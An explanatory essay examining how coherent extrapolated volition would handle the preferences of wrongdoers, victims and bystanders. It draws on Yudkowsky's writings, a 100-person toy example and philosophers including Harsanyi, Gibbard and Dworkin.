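# How extrapolated volition treats the preferences of wrongdoers and victims

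## What extrapolated volition is, and why wrongdoers and victims are a hard case

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if she were better informed, had reflected longer and were closer to the person she wishes to be. It is one kind of idealised preference, which is any preference a person would have if she knew more or reasoned better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree on. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

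"Humankind" here means everyone alive, including people who have tortured and killed, people who survived them, and people who want the torturers hanged. They all have wishes about one another, and some of those wishes are for harm.

### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

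The 2004 text gives several answers to what went wrong when Fred got box A. Fred would be disappointed, and he would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He also wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and with the right facts he would have picked B. These answers agree about the diamond, so nobody needs to choose between them, but they can conflict when someone wishes to see a man punished. A survivor might feel lasting satisfaction at an execution and never regret it, although she wanted it only because she was wrong about who gave the order.

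Fred's case is also easy because the better-informed Fred is close to the real one. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated volition "distance". At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained; at medium distance, she would need long education and argument first; at long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky allows people to appeal to each other's extrapolated volition only at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others must accept his decision, because people are too unreliable at guessing what others "really" want and too fond of meddling. Yudkowsky lets the AI extrapolate further. If a survivor has heard every argument for mercy and still wants her torturer punished, a human adviser would therefore have to accept her wish, but the AI's extrapolation could leave it out.

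### The four conditions

Yudkowsky's definition asks what we would wish for under four conditions.

- *If we knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is. An even homelier case comes from Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*: a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it. The condition also covers thinking better, and the later account adds weighing more arguments. There, a person who wants revenge on the Capulets gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
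- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* A man campaigns against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart, as he believes. Shown a printout of his own emotions, he finds bitterness towards people who wear them, and he drops the campaign. (The 2004 illustration is darker and concerns Fred's wish to kill a man named Steve.)
- *If we had grown up farther together.* The extrapolation should not model the person you would become alone in a padded cell. Two neighbours with a feud might have settled it after thirty more years of sharing a fence, and the AI should take that into account.

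In the diamond and lemonade examples, extrapolation keeps the person's goal and corrects how they pursue it. In the green shoes example, it removes the goal itself. Most of the dispute about vengeful and cruel wishes is over this second kind of change, and the first two examples give it less support than they seem to.

The word "coherent" then limits what the AI does with the results. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, extrapolated, would want not to be destroyed by a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the paperclip machine and leave pizza toppings alone. In the 2004 text, a bare majority does not decide the outcome, since a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The text also requires less agreement to stop something than to make something specific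 happen.

### A hundred people

To see more easily who gains and who loses, suppose that 100 people are alive: a ruler guilty of atrocities, 9 of his enforcers, 30 surviving victims and 60 bystanders. The ruler and his enforcers also killed 20 people, who are not counted in the 100. The ruler is an "entrenched wrongdoer", which here means someone who has done serious wrong and still has enough power to resist or wreck a settlement. In real cases, enforcers are sometimes victims too, and bystanders are not always innocent.

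In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020), a researcher on global catastrophic risk, splits any scheme of this sort into three choices: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to establish what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). For CEV, standing is the question of who is in the extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. Measurement is the question of which of their wishes survive extrapolation, and aggregation is the question of how to combine those wishes. Baum insists that designers must answer all three in advance. A process can change who counts, but only by the rules it started with, much as women first got the vote in the United States when men voted to give it to them.

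The ruler has already gained at the first step, because CEV's base is people now living, which excludes the 20 dead. Had they lived, the victims would have been 50 of 120 people (42%) and the ruler's camp 10 of 120 (8%). The murders cut the victims' share to 30% and raised that of the ruler's camp to 10%. Baum's later paper, GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that all three choices are open to manipulation, and killing the people who would have counted against you is about the crudest form.

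Yudkowsky partly answers this on Arbital. He describes counting all living people as a simple way to include everyone in the current political process, and adds that a supermajority of their extrapolated volitions could still choose to include the dead. If that meant two thirds, and the ruler's camp voted against, the 30 survivors would need the votes of 37 of the 60 bystanders to include the dead.

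One could instead exclude the ruler from the base. Baum considers this for the "very bad people", but somebody must first define who they are. Ideas of who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over the centuries, and the ruler himself would presumably exclude the survivors who resisted him first.

A loss at the second step is harder to notice. If extrapolation removes a survivor's wish to see the ruler suffer, nobody ever weighs that wish against anything. The same goes for the ruler's wish to rule. Reflection may not always make wishes milder. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Benatar probably did not hold that view before thinking hard about it. Baum also doubts that growing up together necessarily helps, since groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own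 members.

At the third step, the strength of wishes matters, partly because rankings alone can form a cycle in which majorities prefer trial to exile, exile to amnesty, and amnesty to trial. Counting intensity breaks the cycle, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, and Baum points out that people hold some values sacred and refuse to trade them for anything. For example, a survivor might accept nothing in return for an amnesty, while a ruler might accept nothing in return for stepping down. Taken at face value, these are two infinitely strong wishes in opposite directions, so any rule that decides between them has to treat at least one as weaker than the person says it is.

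### What a victim might want

"I want him locked up" can express several different wishes, and an extrapolation might keep one and drop another.

| Wish | What the person wants | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty for its own sake | Somebody's suffering, because it pleases her | Any sufferer, guilty or not |
| Revenge | The suffering of the one who hurt her or hers | His pain, preferably with her there to see it |
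| Retributive preference | That a wrongdoer suffer because he deserves it | A proportionate punishment, even if nothing else comes of it |
| Protection | That neither he nor anyone like him does it again | Confinement, or a penalty that deters |
| Acknowledgement or repair | That he and others admit the wrong and make good what they can | The truth, an apology, restitution |

The philosophical theory behind the third wish is retributivism, which holds that people who commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer in proportion, and that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to ensure that they do. It also forbids punishing the innocent and punishing the guilty more than they deserve.

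The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between retribution and revenge, which look alike from outside. On his account, revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution involves either no feeling or pleasure at justice being done. Because revenge is personal, a stranger can hardly want it against the ruler, but can still want retribution.

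The same entry has a thought experiment that separates the wishes more clearly than definitions do. A rapist falls ill and can never attack anyone again. He has money, so he has no reason to commit other crimes. He lives on a tropical island and occasionally reports to a prison to be filmed in prison clothes. The public believes he is imprisoned, so the film deters others as effectively as a real sentence would.

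If the ruler were on that island, permanently harmless, a survivor who wanted only protection would have all she wanted. If she still objected on learning the truth, she wanted something more. She may have wanted him to suffer, to get what he deserves, or to make an honest admission, since the one in the film is fake. (Cruelty could be satisfied by anyone's suffering, not just the ruler's.) This matters for CEV because a superintelligence could presumably make the ruler harmless without hurting him. Someone who demanded prison purely out of fear would then drop the demand under the first condition, knowing more, just as Fred drops his demand for box A. The hard cases are the wishes that would remain even if everyone were safe.

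Even those are hard to sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines punishment as including a message of condemnation, so what sounds like a wish for suffering may partly be a wish for someone to say publicly that the act was wrong. Critics of retributivism suspect that cruelty and envy can pass for a desire for justice. Victims and wrongdoers can also each have either kind of wish. Some survivors may have come to enjoy cruelty, and the ruler may sincerely believe that the people he killed deserved it, which would make his wish retributive, however monstrous.

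### An ideal for later

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can make it reliably pursue a very complicated target. He says the first powerful AI anyone builds should carry out a limited task, and CEV might be the aim that everyone in a project accepts in advance for their second. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he calls CEV "unworkable" on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated. In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, he says that trying to implement CEV was probably never a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate.

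Yudkowsky did not drop the idea, though. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on the forum he founded, says he regarded CEV as obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He does exclaim in the 2004 text that the essay is already obsolete, but in context he is complaining that he had confused a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a finished world to live in. He keeps the procedure and gives less importance to the rules about how much agreement an action needs, which he now thinks belong mainly to the finished world.

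Recent writers are more cautious about CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, with no independent standard to check it against. If idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a CEV agent would deceive. The objection is much more serious if idealised humanity would approve of the ruler's torture chamber.

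### Two tests

If people are meant to agree on CEV beforehand, both the ruler and the survivors must be able to accept the prospect of it, and these are two separate requirements.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. An arrangement is *stabilising* if those able to wreck it have too little reason to try. It is *legitimate* if it has a rightful claim to acceptance from those subject to it, including those who lose by it.

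A legitimate settlement isn't necessarily safe from sabotage, or vice versa. If the ruler keeps his palace and is promised that nobody will ever prosecute him, he may well leave the project alone, but it is hard to see why the 30 people he tortured should accept that deal. If the other 99, including his own enforcers, agree after a fair hearing that he must give up everything, that might be about as legitimate as a settlement can be, but he would still have every reason to sabotage it. Survivors can also become saboteurs if they have the means and the settlement insults them enough.

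The stability test depends on who can do damage and what it takes to satisfy them, while the legitimacy test depends on what people are owed. Killing 20 people reduces the number who can make trouble, but not what the killers owe. Arbital gives both kinds of reason for its choice of whose volitions to extrapolate. It leaves out the dead partly because they cannot complain. Young children and uncontacted tribes cannot complain either, but it includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would be a rotten thing to do.

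A commenter on the same page argues that if the purpose is to keep people from fighting, the natural course is to give each person enough influence that he has no incentive to defect. He says equal weights give an incentive to defect to nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. By his reasoning, the ruler among the hundred would get far more than one vote in a hundred, because of the same power that let him commit the atrocities.

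## What the proposals of 2004 and 2016 say about hatred, revenge and bad people

The fullest treatment of a wish to harm in the 2004 text concerns Fred, the man with the diamond, who now wants to kill a man called Steve. Yudkowsky tells the story twice. The first Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on his behalf would not be helping him, and few readers will disagree. The second Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds four things:

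- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.
- He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the rest is rationalisation.
- A Fred with less hatred would repudiate the plan and be horrified that he ever had it.

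Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, so the present Fred would need a lot of persuading.

The conclusion is convincing largely because Fred already rejects hatred as a reason and already wants to be rid of it. If he instead thought hating Steve was right and hoped to hate him more steadily, the AI could still work out what a less hateful Fred would say, but it would have no reason in Fred's own values to listen to that Fred. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", meaning what we are, from the "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants extrapolation to include the second. That is reassuring about people who wish they were kinder, but less so about a fanatic, who may wish he were more ruthless.

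The second Fred's stated reason is also false, so it is easy to dismiss. A survivor who says that the ruler hurts people and must be stopped is right, however much she hates him, and the AI would still have to address her reason if it removed her hatred.

As a further filter, Yudkowsky has the AI ask Fred, but never Steve, whether Fred wants this desire included in his volition. A survivor who believes she owes her anger to the dead could therefore keep it in her volition, and so could a persecutor who is proud of his anger. Steve is safe only if Fred's conscience leads him to exclude the desire or enough other people object.

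### Talking someone out of revenge

The long talk about the Capulets on Arbital is an argument about what revenge does to civilisations, and it should persuade someone who had never considered where a feud leads. But a superintelligence could presumably punish one guilty Capulet and prevent every reprisal, avoiding most of the damage that made the talk persuasive. Someone with a retributive preference might also accept the whole argument and still think that this particular murderer deserves to suffer.

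The AI may change her mind only in certain ways. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the companion page, distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. In the page's thought experiment, a pill makes you want to murder twelve-year-olds, but murdering them would still be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to forgiveness. If a pill made a survivor stop wanting the ruler punished, that would not show that the ruler should go free. Reducing Fred's hatred seems similar to giving him a pill, except that Fred wanted to stop hating. If the AI calmed a survivor who didn't want to stop hating, and then reported that she no longer wanted punishment, it would have learned very little about what she wanted.

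The companion page also abandons the idea that a valid moral argument must persuade everyone. An AI that wants only paperclips would go on making them without making a mistake. People are much more like each other than like that AI, but Arbital's page on CEV says it is unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions. So the long talk will probably fail to persuade some people, and the AI carrying out CEV will have to weigh their wish for revenge against what everyone else wants.

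### Do hatreds cancel out?

Yudkowsky hopes that hatreds will cancel out while loving wishes add up, like the photons in a laser. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and Indians and Pakistanis, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone.

The claim holds in a first test, where the hundred people from the earlier example are split into two groups of 50 that hate each other. Each group wants the other to suffer and wants just as strongly not to suffer itself, so 50 people favor harming each group and 50 oppose it. If all 100 also have a faint wish for everybody to have enough to eat, that wish wins easily because nobody opposes it.

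In the earlier example of the ruler, his 9 enforcers, 30 survivors and 60 bystanders, each person's wish can be assigned an invented strength. The survivors hate the ruler, so each wants him punished with a strength of 10. The bystanders only dislike him, so each wants it with a strength of 1. The ruler and his enforcers each oppose it with a strength of 10.

| Whom the harm would fall on | For | Against | Balance |
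|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two groups of 50 that hate each other | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 0 |
| The ruler, defended by his camp of 10 | 30 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 360 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 260 for |
| An innocent minority of 10, hated by 30 and disliked by 60 | 30 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 360 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 260 for |

People's wishes reinforce each other when combined if enough of them share a target, and this is as true of hatred for one man as of kindness. Loving wishes can still conflict, for example when fifty parents each want the last place at a school for their own child. Kindness helps only to the extent that kind people tend to include everyone in their wishes.

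The last row is alarming because the sums for a hated tyrant and a hated minority are identical. Only the extrapolation that comes before the adding could distinguish the two cases. Yudkowsky expects better knowledge to remove many disagreements, and people who hate a minority over an invented crime might stop once they knew the truth. But knowledge may increase hatred of the tyrant. If the bystanders learned what went on in his prisons and their dislike rose from 1 to 5, the total in favour of punishing him would rise from 360 to 600.

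None of this proves that a wish to punish would remain after extrapolation. Yudkowsky's claim is about what people would want afterwards, and the survivors might be less intent on punishment by then. He also says that the AI must not force agreement, and that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent.

People are not necessarily safe even when opposing hatreds cancel out. LessWrong's reference page quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what it extrapolates. Suppose two groups of 50 people hate each other, and one group has all the guns. Stopping a massacre would also have 50 people for it and 50 against, so an AI that waited for agreement would not intervene. The rule that preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen might save the unarmed group.

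### Could ten people block a punishment?

The same rule might save the ruler, whose camp is the same size as the strong 10% in Yudkowsky's own example. However, while the 60 bystanders only weakly want punishment, the 30 survivors on their side want it strongly. With the strengths invented for this example, the ten could block punishment only if a "no" counted at least 3.6 times as much as a "yes", and Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much more a "no" should count.

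He also gives less weight to "muddled" opposition, meaning wishes that contradict themselves. An enforcer might defend the ruler because he fears being tried himself, but privately want the ruler gone. If five of the enforcers were like this and counted at half strength, the opposition would fall to 75, and a "no" would have to count 4.8 times as much.

The result also depends on which outcome counts as the "yes". The narrower the future that the AI would steer people into, the more agreement it needs. Hanging the ruler on a particular morning is a very narrow outcome, while ending his rule is closer to preventing further harm, which needs less agreement. Under the 2004 rules, the AI would probably more readily remove him from power than make him suffer, so a survivor who wanted protection would be more likely to get their wish than one who wanted retribution. The ruler would argue that,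 because he already holds power, removing him is the drastic change and he is the one saying "no".

Yudkowsky demoted these weighting rules before he published the essay. He worried that if the starting procedure required compromise, people would have to compromise even over how to remove that requirement, and he came to think that a strong enough win might need to rewrite the procedure entirely. The ruler's ten therefore have no guaranteed veto, and the unarmed 50 have less protection.

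Arbital later brings back something similar through parliamentary bargaining. Most people would presumably get little out of hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small group that strongly opposes such harm should be able to prevent it. This works because the majority hardly cares, so it may not protect the ruler or a minority from people who hate them and care a great deal about hurting them.

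### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Dennis, a character in the 2004 text, refuses to be one voice among many. He says it is fair for him to own the world outright and unfair for CEV to stop him. Yudkowsky answers the bystander who raises the objection on Dennis's behalf, rather than trying to refute Dennis. He asks her what general policy she would recommend, given that he will delete her own name from any advice she offers. She cannot tell him to give the world to her, and she hardly wants him to give it to Dennis. Dennis's complaint therefore does not affect the design, although the AI still extrapolates his volition and counts it like anyone else's.

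The ruler is like Dennis, but has an army. Removing his name from the rule does not entirely remove his advantage, because he could recommend giving the most weight to whoever already has the most power. The Arbital commenter who wanted everyone to have enough influence not to defect also lists several rules that name no one but suit the people who propose them. A rich woman favours weighting people by their present influence, a mother of many children favours counting future generations, and an old-fashioned man favours counting everyone who has ever lived.

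People also asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that they would probably fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as a careless university team would fill it with smiley faces. He then imagines far more capable programmers who fear making a terrible mistake. These programmers keep their morals, and would still reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men.

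These programmers ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to study the Qur'an, and might accept only advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self and to extrapolate the volition of the whole world, because he would never agree to include only Muslims. Since only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam, as they expect everyone would.

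The agreement depends heavily on that expectation. Yudkowsky does not share it, so the two sides accept the same procedure while predicting different results. A ruler who is sure that later generations will approve of what he did and a survivor who is sure that they will condemn it could accept CEV on the same terms, though one of them would be wrong about the result.

The argument also depends on people who fear being wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by Dennises or by people without moral caution, and asks whether the rest would have anything left to fight over. He says he doesn't know. These exclusions cover the ruler and, presumably, the actual members of al-Qaeda.

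### If most people are bad

The 2004 text describes a much worse case than one bad man, in which only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and the other 80% are what Yudkowsky calls "bastards". Ordinary selfishness would stop the 80% from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent conscious beings, which would not harm the voters. They might also rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or make sure that the 20% grew up to be bastards too. Yudkowsky admits that, as he then understood CEV, all this was "a real possibility".

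Bystanders could vote to leave the survivors out of the next round even if they aren't sadists. Suppose the 60 bystanders have moved into houses that belonged to the ruler's victims. They bear the survivors no ill will, but they would like to keep the houses. Together with the ruler's camp, they could exclude the survivors by 70 votes to 30.

Yudkowsky asks people who despise humanity what they are comparing it with. He argues that anyone who calls people rotten has an idea of something nicer, and that this idea came from a human brain, so extrapolation has something to work with. This is a fair point about the person complaining, but it doesn't show that most people share the idea or care about it. Yudkowsky concedes that his belief that they do is only intuition.

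Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating compassion while leaving out hatred, because somebody would first have to judge compassion the better of the two. He would rather extrapolate people's ability to make that judgement than write in his own verdict. He also strongly dislikes giving wise and kind people more weight, because it smacks of disenfranchisement and because programmers who supplied their own definition of kindness would be taking over the world by proxy. A ruler who tortured people therefore starts with the same weight as each of his victims.

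Yudkowsky also refuses to write in a bill of rights. Someone who feels that a right holds regardless of what anyone thinks would still have to put that feeling into the AI, and a minority's moral perception would then govern everyone else. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would add a bill of rights itself, and would then say he should never have left such things to a vote. The delay matters for the hundred people, because a right not to be tortured would protect the ruler and the survivors from each other, and neither would have it at the start.

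If CEV's results were intolerable, Yudkowsky would let the programmers abandon it and try again, up to about three times. One fallback is to extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism. Another is an imaginary civilisation of very nice people. Either would get rid of the ruler's wishes, but the survivors' wishes would go too, since the AI would no longer be extrapolating any actual person. (Arbital later proposes a three-stage check against selfish majorities, which keeps real people in.)

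### The Last Judge

Someone has to decide whether the results are intolerable, and Yudkowsky suggests that this might be a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome once and answers only "proceed" or "stop". He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." On Arbital, he imagines the judge as a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no.

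The judge's job would be difficult because Yudkowsky thinks any good future is bound to contain something that horrifies people today. Most American abolitionists of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage if shown the year 2000. The judge therefore should not stop the AI just because he is horrified.

When the judge looks at the future of the hundred, he might see the ruler living unpunished in a pleasant house by the sea and survivors who seem content. That might be moral progress, or the extrapolation might have worn the survivors down, and a single look may not be enough to tell. Or the judge might see the ruler screaming in a cell while 90 people approve, in a future that is otherwise wonderful. The judge cannot approve that future on the condition that the torture stops, and if he rejects it, the other 99 lose everything the AI would have done for them. A conscientious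 judge might well let the torture go ahead. The off switch is a sensible precaution against a ruined world, but it does much less to protect one person whom the majority wants to hurt.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers a version in which the judge is an extrapolated person too. The judge's off switch might fail for technical reasons, or reckless people might remove it. A careful team might also disable it because the judge kept saying stop and they feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. The post also claims that an extrapolated judge might approve an AI that hurts the person the designers extrapolated. The scenario is contrived, since the resulting mind realises that it did not come from a human and feels too uncomfortable to overrule humans. But the argument also includes a character called Bill, one of billions, who has no special connection to the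 judge and no say over which wishes about him the AI adopts. The ruler and every survivor among the hundred are in Bill's position. The post does not reject off switches, and compares them to seat belts, which are dangerous only to a driver who thinks they make every crash safe.

### The dead have no vote

The 20 people killed by the ruler and his enforcers are in a worse position than Bill, because the AI never extrapolates them, while their killers are alive and have votes. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that a supermajority of the living can still choose to include the dead. He uses the physicist Leo Szilard as an example, though Szilard could not object if they left him out.

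He argues similarly that the living can protect animals later if that is right. But he notices that this argument, taken alone, would let the builders extrapolate only themselves and rely on their own better judgement to include everyone else. He answers that everyone else can get angry and withdraw their support. Dead people can't, so this reason for including the survivors doesn't apply to the 20. Leaving out the dead looks like a harmless simplification in Szilard's case, but it is much harder to accept when somebody cannot protest because one of the people being extrapolated murdered him.

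The reply is also weakest when the fewest victims survive. With 30 survivors, a two-thirds vote to include the dead needed support from 37 of the 60 bystanders. If the ruler had killed the survivors as well, 70 people would be left, and the vote would need 47 of the 60 bystanders, with no survivors to argue for it. The wish to punish him would also shrink, from 360 for and 100 against on the earlier numbers to 60 for and 100 against. A ruler who expected CEV to run next year would therefore have a reason to kill the survivors before then.

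There are practical excuses for leaving out the dead. To extrapolate someone, the AI needs at least an approximate model of his mind. For a man who was shot years ago, it might have only letters, other people's memories and police files, some of which would belong to the people who shot him. The living can also speak for the dead, since a survivor's wish for justice for her brother counts as her own wish. But extrapolation could remove that wish, as it could any other, and a man with no family left would depend on strangers to want justice for him.

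## Philosophical arguments for discounting malicious and vengeful wishes

Yudkowsky would not write a ban on hatred into CEV, and he hoped that extrapolation would deal with most of it. Philosophers and economists had debated for decades whether such a hope was justified, usually without considering AI. Some thought that people would lose most of their cruel wishes if they had enough information. Others expected many cruel wishes to survive and wanted a rule to exclude them.

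### What information can remove

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), considers a desire rational if it would survive what he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter. Nobody may praise, scold or reward her during it, because Brandt wants only the facts to influence her desires. Desires that rest on false beliefs or grew out of a few untypical experiences should fade under this treatment.

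In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of a man who had a bad teacher and, many years later, dislikes a stranger with the same accent. Harsanyi thinks that this dislike makes no sense, but that the man has good reasons to resent the teacher. By the same reasoning, going over the facts might cure a bystander who hates a whole province because one man from it robbed him as a child. But it would leave a survivor's resentment of the ruler largely unchanged, since he did torture her. Dwelling on the facts vividly and repeatedly might even strengthen her resentment.

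In two 1986 papers, Peter Railton pointed out that what a perfectly informed person wants for herself may not help someone who knows less. A perfectly informed person would never need a map, for example. He therefore asked what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a familiar glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead.

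The ruler's informed adviser could still be cruel, since full information and sound planning don't require kindness, and he could use what he knows to help the ruler find the surviving witnesses. But Railton uses the adviser only to settle what is good for the person being advised. For morality, Railton asks what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, so the victims' interests would outweigh the ruler's cruel wishes even if he never gave them up. This works when few people are cruel, but it gives less protection to the hated minority of ten in the earlier example, because the wishes of the many people who hate them could together outweigh their interests.

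### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented a character who shows how little information might achieve. His ideally coherent Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts, makes no mistakes in logic and, on reflection, is glad to be the way he is. (The historical emperor was presumably less well organised.)

Of Yudkowsky's four conditions, only having grown up farther together has much chance of changing a sadist who wishes he were crueller. Knowing more, about anatomy for example, and thinking faster would make him better at hurting people, and being more the person he wished he were would make him crueller. Growing up farther together would have to change what he cares about, because he has made no error for others to correct.

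Some strange wishes give extrapolation an internal conflict to work with. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, describes a version of him whose preferences change at midnight. He schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday and regrets it when Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later preferences conflict. Caligula has no such conflict because he wants the same thing all week.

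Street is a proceduralist about reasons. She thinks that what a person has reason to do follows from their own values, once they have the facts straight and have made those values consistent. She accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, but adds that he would be very unlike any human being and that everyone else would still have reason to lock him up. Christine Korsgaard, also a proceduralist, would deny that he is coherent. She argues that to value anything, he must value his own capacity to choose ends, and then he cannot consistently despise it in others. Gibbard raised Caligula as an objection to Korsgaard, and it is a good one, since a man might value that capacity only because it is his.

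A moral realist replies that other people's agony is bad whatever Caligula thinks of it, so he is missing a fact after all. If the AI treated moral facts as part of "knowing more", it could correct him much as it corrects Fred about the diamond. But Caligula might learn that torture is wrong and still want to torture people. Someone would also have to tell the AI what the moral facts are, and fanatics, who tend to be moral realists too, would want it to use their own moral beliefs.

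Yudkowsky is closer to Street here, as his view of the paperclip AI shows. If one of the ruler's 9 enforcers were a Caligula, CEV would include that enforcer's wish, and only other people's opposition would count against it.

### Striking malice out by rule

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences, which may come from mistakes or a burst of emotion, from her true ones. Her true preferences are those she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to choosing rationally. He counts only true preferences towards social utility, his measure of how well things go for everyone together. Even among these, he excludes antisocial preferences, meaning wishes for another person's loss for its own sake. "Sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" therefore get no weight, even if they survive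 reflection.

John Harsanyi argues that a utilitarian helps people get what they want because he wishes them well. Wishing someone well cannot oblige the utilitarian to help that person hurt others out of spite, so the spite gives him no reason to act. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his spite is excluded.

This argument is convincing if goodwill is the reason for counting people's wishes. But CEV also counts them to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI. If the builders consult a ruler because he has an army, showing that his wishes are spiteful does not remove their reason for consulting him.

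Harsanyi also gives no test for what belongs on his list. He mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who held that people need respect only each other's legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson never said clearly which interests were legitimate. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion. The lack of a test matters here because the list includes "resentment". By Harsanyi's own later account, the pupil has good reasons to resent his bad teacher, yet the earlier rule would exclude that resentment along with sadism.

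Many people find it inadequate to count malicious wishes and rely on kinder ones to outweigh them. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) explains why in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, using a case from the economist Amartya Sen. In one possible future, the government gives a poor man some of a rich man's money. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which he enjoys exactly as much as he would have enjoyed the money. If the rich man is equally badly off either way, someone who looks only at total satisfaction has no reason to prefer the first future.

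R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, answered a similar challenge by saying that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Harsanyi pointed out that numbers also matter, and that with enough Nazis and few enough Jews, the Nazis' desires would outweigh the suffering. Chang notes that discounting such desires would not solve this problem, since with a high enough ratio of Nazis to Jews the total would still favour genocide.

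In the example of the hated minority of ten, harming them won by 360 to 100. If hostile wishes counted for a quarter of their weight, the 360 would fall to 90 and the ten would be safe. But if there were 101 mildly hostile bystanders instead of 60, the discounted total would be just over 100, and the ten would lose again.

### Wishes about what other people get

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), would exclude all external preferences, not only malicious ones. He calls a preference external if it is about what other people should have, and personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. Chang quotes his example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

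Dworkin's reason for excluding malicious wishes is that utilitarianism appeals to people because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If other people's contempt also counts, then what someone gets depends partly on how much others like him. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out a wish somebody really has would undercount the person who has it. Chang agrees with Hart to the extent that counting such wishes looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count.

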